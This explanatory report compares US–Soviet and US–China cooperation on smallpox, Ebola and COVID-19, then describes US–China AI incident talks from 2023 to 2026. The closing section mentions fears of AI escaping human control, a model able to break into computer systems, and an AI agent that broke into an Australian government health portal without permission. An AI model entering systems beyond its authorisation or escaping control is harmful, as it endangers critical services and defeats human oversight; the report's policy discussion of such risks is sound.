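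The delay came from a dispute over wording. According to *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*, a legal commentary, the United States objected to any mention of the WHO, even an indirect one. China rejected an American proposal to refer to states' commitments to transparency and accountability. Each government refused wording that would have supported the other's account of who had failed. Praise for the WHO would have undercut Trump's claim that the organisation served China, and a reference to transparency would have drawn attention to China's handling of the outbreak in Wuhan.

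France and Tunisia drafted a compromise that left out both, along with the International Health Regulations. SABC News reports that the text cited a General Assembly resolution that mentions the WHO, so China got an indirect reference. All fifteen members voted for the compromise (UN Security Council, 2020), submitting their votes by letter because of the pandemic.

The resolution supported Secretary-General António Guterres's appeal for a global ceasefire and asked armed groups to stop fighting for at least 90 days so that aid could reach civilians. It achieved very little. Rome Reports' *UN Security Council's COVID-19 resolution* (2020) quotes Guterres as saying that his March appeal had brought some results, but that they had since expired or broken down. A month after the vote, Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) concluded that the appeal "has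 fallen flat". An earlier resolution might have done more, since some armed groups had responded to Guterres in the spring.

The Council did not control vaccines or hospitals, so its delay directly caused few deaths. Even in 2014 it only made requests. But Smith believes that agreement between the United States and China in the Council helped keep politics out of the Ebola response, because other governments could see that the two were on the same side. In 2020, those governments saw the two countries opposing each other.

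### How cooperation broke down

In 2020 a foreign team in Wuhan might have found evidence that Chinese officials had let the virus spread, a risk China had not faced during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. This gave the government a reason to limit access, which made other countries suspicious. Still, an outbreak inside one rival does not rule out cooperation. American and Chinese health agencies built a partnership after SARS, which had also begun in China and which the government had also concealed. But SARS infected only about 8,100 people worldwide, few of them in the United States, so no American leader had to explain a disaster at home.

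COVID-19 struck China and the United States within weeks of each other. During the Ebola epidemic, the two governments could spare doctors, aircraft and protective suits for West Africa because their own hospitals did not need them. In 2020 both had to treat their own patients first, and neither had much to offer during the other's worst weeks.

The United States and China also needed the same goods. Before the pandemic China made about half of the world's medical masks. It bought large quantities abroad in January and February, when American companies were still exporting them, and by March American hospitals were running short. Countries had to compete for masks, whereas they had all benefited from the end of smallpox. The shortage also caused disputes between allies. In April the American manufacturer 3M said that the White House had asked it to stop exporting masks to Canada and Latin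 America. Scarcity would therefore have caused conflict even without the US–China rivalry, though the rivalry made each side more afraid of depending on the other.

The United States and China raced separately to develop vaccines. The United States spent more than $10 billion in 2020 on development and advance orders, while Chinese companies developed their own vaccines. In July, American prosecutors accused two Chinese hackers of probing the networks of companies working on vaccines. Both countries had vaccines within a year of the outbreak, and the several independent attempts improved the odds of success. But working separately was bad for distribution, because each government served its own population and chosen partners first.

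Leaders on both sides also had something to gain from blaming the other. On 12 March Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Within days Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus". He faced an election in November, and the Chinese leadership faced public anger over Li Wenliang, who had died of COVID-19 in February. The dispute over the virus's origin then made it harder for either side to back down. American officials promoted the possibility that it had escaped from a Wuhan laboratory, while the Chinese government rejected this and restricted access to early data. Scientists could not treat the origin as a purely technical question, because a joint investigation could have found one side at fault.

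Smith attributes part of the failure to leaders who treated the threat as geopolitical instead of scientific. The timing supports this and suggests a motive. In January, Trump praised China's transparency, although its government was already withholding information about the outbreak. He became critical in March, as the virus spread through the United States. China's early secrecy gave him grounds for accusing it, but the damage at home gave him a much stronger motive to do so. China could answer American complaints about its Ebola aid by sending more doctors, but it could not answer accusations of responsibility for the COVID-19 deaths that way.

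### Shared data and shared vaccines

Some cooperation survived because it did not need the two governments to agree. The biotechnology company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days after Zhang's team published the genome, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. American scientists could use the sequence without a treaty or any discussion with Beijing. Researchers in the two countries also kept publishing papers together, and the disease-control agencies never entirely lost contact. The CDC reports that its China office still works with its Chinese counterpart and helps train epidemiologists in the programme that Quick had advised.

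Governments also financed vaccines together through COVAX, a scheme that the WHO and two international vaccine organisations set up in 2020. Members were to pool their money, buy several vaccines and share the doses among countries. China joined in October 2020. The Trump administration refused, partly because of the WHO's role, and the United States joined only after Biden became president in January 2021. By then it was too late for the two rivals to shape COVAX's first purchases together.

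COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply. The scheme also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports in the spring of 2021, when its own epidemic became catastrophic. COVAX eventually supplied nearly two billion doses, many after the worst waves had passed.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

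The World Health Assembly tried to correct these failures with a treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which it adopted in May 2025. Governments cannot yet sign or ratify it because they have not finished its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. According to the WHO's explanation, reproduced in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), countries would quickly provide dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would receive a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that others developed from them.

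Richer and poorer countries disagree about how to enforce this. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously. But a company can't be held to a promise to share the resulting vaccine if nobody knows it used the sequence. The events of 2020 support both sides. Vaccine developers could start work at once because Zhang's sequence was open to everyone, but that openness did not secure doses for countries that could not afford to order early.

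The Assembly had expected the annex in May 2026 but had to give the negotiators another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that at another round in September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories should belong to the system. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan 2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou then rejoined the leadership of the negotiations. After the November round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed that governments still aim to finish by May 2027. The agreement would bind only the countries that ratify it. The United States will not ratify it under its present policy, because Trump withdrew the country from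 the talks in January 2025 when he ordered its departure from the WHO.

### The American withdrawals

Trump moved twice to withdraw the United States from the WHO. He announced the first withdrawal in May 2020, calling the organization "China-centric", and gave formal notice that July. The withdrawal needed a year to take effect, so Biden was able to cancel it in January 2021. The second withdrawal took effect in January 2026, according to Truthout's *As Ebola Virus Spreads, We See the Terrifying Effects*, though some accounts date it to 2025, when Trump signed the order.

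His administration also closed USAID, which had led American work on earlier Ebola outbreaks. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the administration froze nearly all foreign aid for 90 days in January 2025 and had cancelled most of the agency's programmes by March. The State Department took over what remained. American aid to the Democratic Republic of the Congo fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $451 million in 2025, according to an aid campaigner quoted in Semafor's *Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts* (2026).

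### Ebola in Congo, 2026

The new arrangements soon faced a large epidemic. On 15 May 2026 laboratories confirmed Ebola in north-eastern Congo, caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a rare species with no approved vaccine or treatment. By 29 November the WHO had counted 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths in Congo, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Only the West African epidemic was larger, and it grew at about half the pace in its first six months, according to Axadle's *DRC’s Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response*.

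The table compares the three largest Ebola epidemics. Apart from the November case count, it follows KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026).

| | West Africa, 2014–2016 | Congo, 2018–2020 | Congo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from confirmed cases to WHO emergency | About 20 weeks | Almost a year | Two days |
| Vaccine at the start | No | Yes | No |
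| Armed conflict in the area | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main US agencies | USAID and CDC | USAID and CDC | State Department and CDC |
| US relations with the WHO | Member | Member | Not a member, no formal coordination |
| US share of donor money | 41% | 34% | 41% of pledges |
| Cases | 28,610 | 3,470 | 12,366 by 29 November |

The WHO raised the alarm far faster than in 2014, and the United States also pledged money quickly. The State Department announced $23 million four days after the first confirmed cases, and by 19 June the United States had pledged $375 million. The United States has therefore not abandoned the fight against Ebola abroad. However, the pledged money may not all be paid, and by July Congress had not approved the White House's request for another $1.4 billion.

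The cuts may have done more damage before the outbreak was known, when the virus could have been circulating undetected for months. *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis* (Kent and Hansler, 2026) reports that the International Rescue Committee, an aid group working in the area, said health funding cuts had weakened disease surveillance. A senior State Department official replied that USAID had no person or programme in the region that would have detected the virus. Both had an interest in the dispute, since the aid group had lost funding and the official was defending the cuts. The WHO blamed the unusual virus, poor local health services and ethnic conflict. All of these factors, including the cuts, could delay detection, and no study has separated their effects.

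The size of the epidemic is even weaker evidence that the withdrawals did harm. Health workers vaccinated more than 236,000 people during the 2018–2020 epidemic in the same war-torn region, but in 2026 they had no proven vaccine. Fighting has also repeatedly driven out medical teams. Uganda, which is more stable and had over 100 CDC staff, ended its outbreak in July after 20 cases.

Considerable capacity remains. *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a joint statement by the agencies involved, published by allAfrica, reports that laboratories increased from two to more than two dozen in six months, and that 104 centres had almost 2,000 beds. But two-thirds of confirmed deaths still occurred outside treatment centres, so beds were no longer the main shortage. Jean Kaseya, the head of the Africa CDC, said that more than 80 percent of new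 cases were people contact tracers had not listed. He called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure", according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026).

American officials no longer coordinate formally with the WHO. Bloomberg Government's *US Ebola Spending Plunged 99% in Five Years Since Last Outbreak* (2026) reported that the United States had no formal delegation at the emergency meetings in Geneva in May. Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that the WHO had been "a little late" in identifying the outbreak. Technical contact continues, however. The response plan by Congo, the WHO and the Africa CDC names the American CDC as a joint leader of surveillance and laboratory work.

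China sent its first medical team in early June. *Chinese team arrives in DR Congo to help fight Ebola* (Nyabiage, 2026) describes a three-month mission to a mining region with many Chinese-backed investments, and the article's headline mentions filling an American void. The teams look too small to fill it. The second team, which left in early July, had five members, according to *China deploys its second medical team to DRC* (Kira, 2026), and a third arrived on 1 August. Over the course of the 2014 epidemic in West Africa, China sent about 1,200 medical workers.

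Zhang (2026) reported in *Second batch of China medical expert teams to head to DRC* that the leader of the second team said it would set up regular channels with the Congolese authorities and international organisations such as the WHO. The United States has given up its formal channel to the WHO, so the two powers can no longer count on dividing the work through it. The Africa CDC, which both countries helped to establish after the West African epidemic, now leads the response with the WHO and could still bring American and Chinese specialists into the same plan.

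## Which conditions separated cooperation from breakdown

In 2020 the United States and China faced a common danger, both belonged to the WHO and had the experience of the 2014 Ebola outbreak, but they did not act together. Comparing the cases suggests eight conditions that might explain why. Nellie Bristol, who wrote the CSIS study of smallpox, names three: a neutral WHO, separate interests for each superpower, and health experts who could work without much political interference.

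1. No blame: neither rival caused the threat, and neither accuses the other of causing it.
2. Separate gains: each government expects to benefit from cooperating, for reasons of its own.
3. A shareable remedy: each side can give away what works against the threat without losing a military or commercial advantage.
4. A neutral body: an organisation that both sides accept can divide the work and take the credit.
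5. Trusted experts: specialists on the two sides trust each other and have enough freedom to settle problems themselves.
6. Checkable facts: each side can verify what the other reports about the threat and the remedy.
7. Enough time: help is still useful when it arrives, even after months of negotiation.
8. Stable relations: the wider relationship may be hostile, but it is not already collapsing.

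The table shows whether each condition held in five cases. "Partly" means a condition held for only one rival, for part of the period or for part of the problem.

| Condition | Smallpox, 1958–1966 | Smallpox, 1967–1980 | China and Ebola | Cuba and Ebola | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate gains | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Shareable remedy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
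| Neutral body | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Trusted experts | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Checkable facts | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Enough time | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Stable relations | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Little cooperation | Coordination and joint work | Mostly parallel action, some joint work | Parallel action | Breakdown, with some scientific contact |

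### The contested scores

The years 1958–1966 count here as a failure of American–Soviet cooperation, although smallpox was disappearing from many countries. Bhattacharya and Campani might dispute that classification. They report that in 1963 the American delegate proposed giving smallpox $10 million from the WHO's regular budget, which the Assembly did not approve. American interest therefore began before Johnson's pledge of 1965. But the American delegates opposed a special smallpox budget that year, so the United States had hardly settled on a policy, while the Soviet Union had clear reasons to act throughout. Separate gains therefore score "partly".

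In the same period the WHO had a mandate to eradicate smallpox but almost no staff for it. American and Soviet scientists trusted each other on polio, but few of them worked on smallpox. The facts were also incomplete, and in 1960 the Soviet representative questioned the WHO's figures. After 1967 foreign laboratories could check Soviet vaccine, but nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was hiding an outbreak, as it did at Aralsk. Relations score "partly" in both smallpox periods because crises alternated with agreements.

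China is rated "yes" for a shareable remedy despite the patent dispute over one Ebola drug, because it could send laboratories and doctors without giving up that kind of advantage. The neutral body is rated "partly" because the UN helped the United States and China to agree, but much of their contact was direct. Trusted experts are rated "no" for Cuba because American and Cuban specialists had very little contact. Relations with Cuba are rated "yes" despite the embargo because the two governments were secretly negotiating to restore ties. Time is rated "partly" for Ebola because some help arrived after the need had passed.

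Some of the COVID-19 scores are harder to settle. The American and Chinese governments would both have gained from ending the pandemic sooner, but their leaders also gained from blaming each other. Specialists in the two countries knew each other but were not free to act on those ties. Any laboratory could check the virus's genome, but outsiders could not check China's early case data. The genome was also free to share, but masks were scarce and vaccines were scarce and valuable, so the remedy scores "no". The WHO was working, but the American government no longer accepted it as neutral. There was too little time to prepare for the first wave, but enough to plan vaccine supplies together. The "no" for relations is the most doubtful score, because the two countries signed a trade agreement in January 2020 and the pandemic caused much of the later damage to relations.

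### What the pattern rules out

In all five cases, both rivals recognised a danger and the WHO existed, so neither condition is enough to produce cooperation. Having plenty of time is not enough either, since the superpowers had far more time in 1958 than anyone had in 2014, and the United States still waited.

Joint work, such as the smallpox programme and the laboratory at Jui, relied on specialists who trusted each other. The simplest kind of cooperation did not require that trust. Cuban doctors, for example, could treat patients in Sierra Leone without knowing anyone at the CDC.

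Separate gains are the only condition rated "yes" in all three successful cases and lower in both failures. This fits the assumption in the economics of eradication that a government takes part when it expects a net benefit. But the result depends on debatable ratings. If stable relations were rated "yes" for 1967–1980 because of détente, that condition would separate the cases equally well.

The two failures also had different causes. Before 1965 the United States lacked a strong enough reason to join, but no one was assigning blame, the vaccine was easy to share and there was no hurry. In 2020 both countries had strong reasons to want the disease controlled, but blame and shortages hindered cooperation. Satisfying a government's self-interest could therefore have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second.

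COVID-19 is the only one of the five cases in which the rivals blamed each other, so the table cannot isolate the effect of blame. Two other cases suggest that blame need not prevent cooperation. SIIS's *China-U.S. Strategic Collaboration* (2021), a set of case studies from a government-affiliated institute in Shanghai, describes how China and the United States worked together to contain the 2008 financial crisis, which had begun in the United States. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* describes a similar success over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid made with chemicals from China. American senators pressed Xi about it in October 2023, and a month later he and President Biden agreed to closer police cooperation.

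In both cases, the country where the problem began could still act on it. The United States could repair its financial system, and China could restrict the chemicals. By March 2020, China could no longer remove the cause of American complaints, because the virus was already spreading in the United States. This may explain why blame did more damage over COVID-19, but two cases are weak evidence. CSIS also credits the fentanyl agreement with saving lives, but its only evidence is that overdose deaths fell over the same period.

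### Two levels of political attention

Cooperation can succeed without constant attention from political leaders. They paid little attention to smallpox once they had approved the programme, and it still worked. The Ebola response in 2014 also worked, with much closer attention from the top. Obama's most senior security officials met about it once or twice a week, and Gayle Smith recalls that Obama attended many of the meetings. Leaders' attention can even do harm, as in 2020, when Trump and Xi were deeply involved and both governments used the COVID-19 crisis to defend themselves and accuse the other.

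SIIS argues that leaders' determination is necessary but not sufficient, because officials must turn it into results through regular contact. The smallpox case supports only part of this. Johnson had to make cooperation possible in 1965, but after that Henderson and Venediktov could manage without presidents. The difference from Ebola probably has to do with speed. The smallpox campaign lasted eleven years, too long to depend on a president's continuing interest, while Ebola cases doubled every 20 days, which left mid-level officials too little time to build trust and find money.

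Both approaches needed officials with enough authority to act. CSIS claims that every major issue the United States and China negotiated effectively over 45 years involved such officials, who also took time to develop personal relations. Henderson and Venediktov fit this description well, but Smith and Ambassador Cui fit it less well because Smith had dealt with Chinese officials only occasionally before 2014. Her authority and the president's interest seem to have mattered more than personal ties.

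The low-attention approach may be harder to use when relations are very bad. CSIS thinks that US–China coordination is now unlikely to develop from the bottom up, because officials and experts risk looking weak if they propose it. Leaders would first have to give them permission, as the US and Soviet governments did for smallpox.

### The two best comparisons

The most useful evidence comes from pairs of rivals that cooperated at one time but not at another, because many of the differences between them stayed the same.

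| | United States and Soviet Union, before and after 1965 | United States and China, 2014 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | The disease, the basic vaccine, the WHO, both political systems | The WHO, China's leader, both political systems |
| Changed | The malaria campaign's prospects, the war in Vietnam, American expert opinion, the cost of vaccination, both countries' leaders, the influence of newly independent states | The disease and its place of origin, blame, shortages, trade relations, American staff in Beijing, the American president, Washington's view of the WHO |

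The smallpox comparison is the better one. The Soviet Union wanted the programme before and after 1965, so the main question is why the United States changed its mind. Most of the changes, chiefly the Vietnam War and the failure of the malaria campaign, gave it new reasons to support the programme. CSIS adds a commercial reason, since USAID-funded programmes had to buy American equipment.

Newly independent governments gave American officials another reason to support smallpox eradication. Manela describes how Paul Lambin, the health minister of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), heard about Johnson's pledge at the World Health Assembly and raised it with USAID in Washington that July. Such visits helped convince the agency that poor countries wanted eradication. In 1958 Upper Volta was still a French territory and could not have sent a minister to ask. The comparison therefore suggests that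 separate gains mattered, but it cannot show which gain was decisive.

The comparison between 2014 and 2020 is much less clear because so many conditions changed at once. A change of Chinese leader cannot explain the breakdown, since Xi was in power both times. SIIS blames the Trump administration's policy of containing China for almost ending cooperation. CSIS blames both governments for quarrelling over the origin of COVID-19, which it says ruined any chance of working together on a vaccine. CSIS's account is more convincing, because SIIS does not mention China's early secrecy in its preface.

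The Congolese Ebola outbreak of 2018 helps to separate some of these changes. Neither rival blamed the other for the outbreak, and they were not competing for scarce masks, yet cooperation had already faded, most likely because relations were worse. COVID-19 then added blame and shortages.

### Does cooperation simply follow general relations?

One view is that rivals cooperate on health simply when their overall relations are better. The decline in cooperation from 2014 to 2018 and 2020 fits this view well. So does the joint work on HIV in China in the early 2000s, which CSIS describes as a product of the American policy of engagement. Agreements between senior American and Chinese health officials encouraged doctors and researchers to work together. In return for American expertise and money, China gave the CDC access to data that American researchers would have struggled to collect at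 home.

The smallpox case fits much less well. Melvyn Leffler's *Cooperation amidst Great Power Rivalry* traces American and Soviet attitudes to cooperation across the Cold War. The two countries signed a cultural exchange agreement in 1958, the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and a ban on most nuclear tests in 1963. In those years the United States gave the smallpox programme almost nothing, although relations good enough to produce these agreements would presumably have allowed cooperation on vaccination too.

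The treaties offered the United States benefits that smallpox eradication did not yet seem to offer. According to Leffler, Kennedy said the main purpose of the test ban was to stop or delay a Chinese atomic bomb, and Khrushchev shared that interest. Kennedy also agreed to sell wheat to the Soviet Union, partly to help American farmers.

A general improvement in relations did not bring about the change of 1965 either. Johnson was blaming Moscow for supporting North Vietnam, and Leffler describes Soviet officials rebuffing offers to negotiate while they built more missiles. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* associates the thaw with Nixon, who announced an "era of negotiation" in 1969, two years after the intensified smallpox programme began. Bristol dates détente from Khrushchev's rise in the 1950s, but in that case it had already begun when the United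 States ignored the Soviet proposal. With either date, détente may explain why the cooperation lasted, but not why it started when it did.

Comparing polio with smallpox is an even closer test, because the two governments and the general state of relations were the same. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) lists the Sabin vaccine and smallpox eradication together as achievements of US–Russian health cooperation, but the polio trials flourished between 1958 and 1960 while the smallpox proposal stalled. The trials gave each side something it lacked, but they also required much less from the US government, so motive was not the only difference.

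Health cooperation is not exempt from politics either. It faltered in 2020, contrary to Hans Zinsser's 1935 claim, quoted by Manela, that cooperation against epidemics "placidly continues, however hostile or competitive other relationships may become".

The overall relationship between two states probably matters most when time is short. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to negotiate and could use the WHO to make up for their lack of trust. In 2014 American and Chinese officials relied on existing contacts, several of which were gone by 2020. Cuba responded quickly despite poor relations with the United States, but it worked through the WHO. This explanation fits the cases, but there are only a few of them.

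Health cooperation may also improve relations. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) looks to the history of such collaboration for ways to ease tensions over Ukraine and Syria. The cases give little reason to expect a large effect. Détente collapsed as the WHO was certifying the end of smallpox, and cooperation on Ebola did not prevent the tariff war.

### How much institutions and method matter

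Bristol considers the WHO the most important reason for the success against smallpox. She cites the official history, which puts the existence of an international organisation first among the reasons. But the WHO published that history and was unlikely to play down its own role. It had also achieved little against smallpox between 1958 and 1966.

By contrast, Frank L. Smith (2020) argues in *A Healthy Dose of Realism* that the smallpox campaign succeeded through a "great-power concert", meaning joint action by the leading states, and that the response to COVID-19 likewise depended on the United States and China. There is good evidence that the WHO did not drive the smallpox programme by itself. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a comparison of smallpox with malaria, not all of the WHO's departments and regional offices supported the effort. The WHO's Director-General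 reportedly told Henderson that he wanted an American in charge so that the Americans would take the blame when the programme failed.

In 1966, developing countries won the WHO budget vote although both superpowers wanted to spend less, a result that great-power cooperation does not explain. The WHO therefore did more than carry out an agreement between Washington and Moscow, although it could not have replaced their money and vaccine.

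The WHO's strength was also partly a result of cooperation, because the governments that used it decided whether it had the money and standing to work. A neutral body is therefore a weaker independent explanation for cooperation than it seems.

A neutral organisation can still allow rivals to support the same work when they cannot cooperate directly. CSIS notes that the United States and China both contributed substantially to Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, although they could not pool their own research on COVID-19. It adds that each government dislikes joining projects led by the other. Their contributions to Gavi were parallel rather than joint, but neither country had to follow the other or praise its conduct.

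Gayle Smith puts more weight on method, including frank, factual discussion. She argues that viruses are easier to defeat than terrorism or nuclear threats because scientists can measure their spread, whereas strategies against human opponents depend on guesses about behaviour. This is plausible for Ebola in 2014, when both sides could see from a graph what they needed to do. But scientists could also measure the spread of COVID-19, and this did not stop the governments from quarrelling over where it came from and who had concealed it.

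How officials deal with their counterparts seems to matter most once both governments have a reason to cooperate. Neither Henderson's discretion about the weak Soviet vaccine nor Smith's frankness with Cui would likely have worked on a government that saw no benefit in helping.

### How far five cases can go

Eight conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 256 ways. Five cases cover at most five of these combinations, so many explanations will fit them. The cases are also not independent, since two are stages of one campaign and the United States appears in all five.

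Researchers have also tended to choose cases because they ended well. CSIS commissioned studies of past cooperation between rivals, and SIIS selected what it calls success stories. Such studies can show what successful cases had in common, but not how often the same conditions failed to produce cooperation. Including the early smallpox years and COVID-19 helps, but anyone who assesses these cases already knows how they turned out, and may be tempted to find strong motives where governments cooperated and weak ones where they did not. This risk is smaller for the American change of 1965, because documents from the time record officials' reasons, and greater for China in 2014, where Smith says one can only surmise what the government intended.

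Participants also supplied much of the evidence. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, Henderson and Klepac (2013) suggest that enough time has passed for an "objective overview", but the overview is Henderson's own. He also claimed that he took the job in Geneva under duress, while Manela found evidence that he wanted it and manoeuvred for it. The written record has gaps too. Bhattacharya and Campani found that WHO officials removed criticism of Afghanistan's commitment from draft reports to avoid losing political support for the programme.

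The main American accounts of 2014 are also closely connected, because Ryan Hass, who co-wrote the CSIS survey, attended the meeting with Cui alongside Smith. Their memories may be accurate, but their accounts are not independent evidence of why China agreed. An equally detailed account from Cui or another Chinese official could change the scores for separate gains and trusted experts.

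## US–China talks on AI emergencies, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China began to discuss AI emergencies before any disaster comparable to smallpox, Ebola or COVID-19 had happened, whereas those diseases were already killing people when rival governments discussed what to do about them. In November 2023 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and approved talks between their governments. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi appeared serious about setting up an emergency line for AI.

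### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and was quickly disappointed. They said the Chinese dismissed American worries about AI escaping human control as almost theoretical. The Chinese soon turned to American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced computer chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Their suspicion was understandable, since the United States was asking for restraint while restricting chip exports to China.

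The delegations were also poorly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's science and industry ministries had only supporting roles. The Chinese government apparently saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, as earlier climate talks had, while the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of security risks. This difference could explain much of the disappointment, even if the Chinese took the danger seriously.

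American officials disagree about how seriously Chinese leaders took the risk of losing control of AI. Sullivan thinks that risk seemed abstract to them because they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts they were as uninterested as they claimed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely.

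The talks' only concrete result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. They affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The narrower wording would still let a military use AI to analyse signs of an attack, for example, as long as a person decided whether to fire. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the dialogue's outcomes modest.

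Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he found it more relaxed about AI and not very interested. The Geneva channel lapsed, and so did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it. The smallpox campaign, by contrast, ran under four American presidents. Its staff worked for the WHO, so a change of government in Washington did not remove them.

### What revived the talks in 2026

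In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with an exceptional ability to break into computer systems. People in government and industry feared that it could be used against banks, hospitals and government databases. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted the two governments to discuss an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China in May. But Aalok Mehta, an AI policy specialist at CSIS, said at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

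The evidence that Mythos alarmed the Chinese comes mainly from Americans. Remler said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", but he was describing their fear of never catching up, not a fear of accidents. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of developing AI and improving its governance when he confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai links the decision to a wider effort to build "strategic stability" between the two countries. Better relations may therefore have mattered to China as much as any one model.

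Chinese experts also gave safety reasons for talking. A paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that one power could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. It adds that neither country would gain if AI helped small groups to misuse biology. Asia Times (2026) reports that other Chinese commentators, along with state media, suspected Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was getting ahead. They also expected more American controls on Chinese AI, which followed within two months.

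Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side at the September talks. They were the first official US–China talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Bessent already dealt with Vice Premier He Lifeng on economic matters, so the AI talks could build on their working relationship. But this also meant that the officials responsible for the AI talks were bargaining over trade.

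According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent said after the preparatory talks that the two sides wanted a common view of the main risks, including out-of-control AI agents. An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps, using software tools and often the internet. If Bessent's account is right, the Chinese side was now willing to discuss a danger it had called theoretical in 2024.

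### The September texts

At their Washington summit on 24 and 25 September, Trump and Xi approved a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents. The American text is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes its passages on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's wording appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

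| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The leaders agreed to establish it |
| Emergency line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
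| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

The texts match closely except in their term for AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term, and the White House says both leaders agreed to use it. The Chinese text still uses "AI", as does China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary published a week later. The difference is probably harmless, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but a strict reader could take "SI incidents" to cover only the most advanced systems.

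The two sides disagree more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. China Economic Net argues that the dialogue could help build global rules and set an example for other countries. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not drift towards global governance, and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The American position leaves little room for an international body to play the part the WHO played against smallpox.

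### Triggers, staff and disclosure

Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer the line on each side.

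Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thinks a likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent entering websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told VOA he expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In 2026 an agent from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government health data portal. A similar break-in at a Chinese portal that did no damage would require a warning under Triolo's threshold but might not under Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warnings, but it would also make each government admit to many more failures.

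The line would need technical staff, whom Triolo would place in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The staff would therefore have to understand what an agent had done and be able to alert a president within hours.

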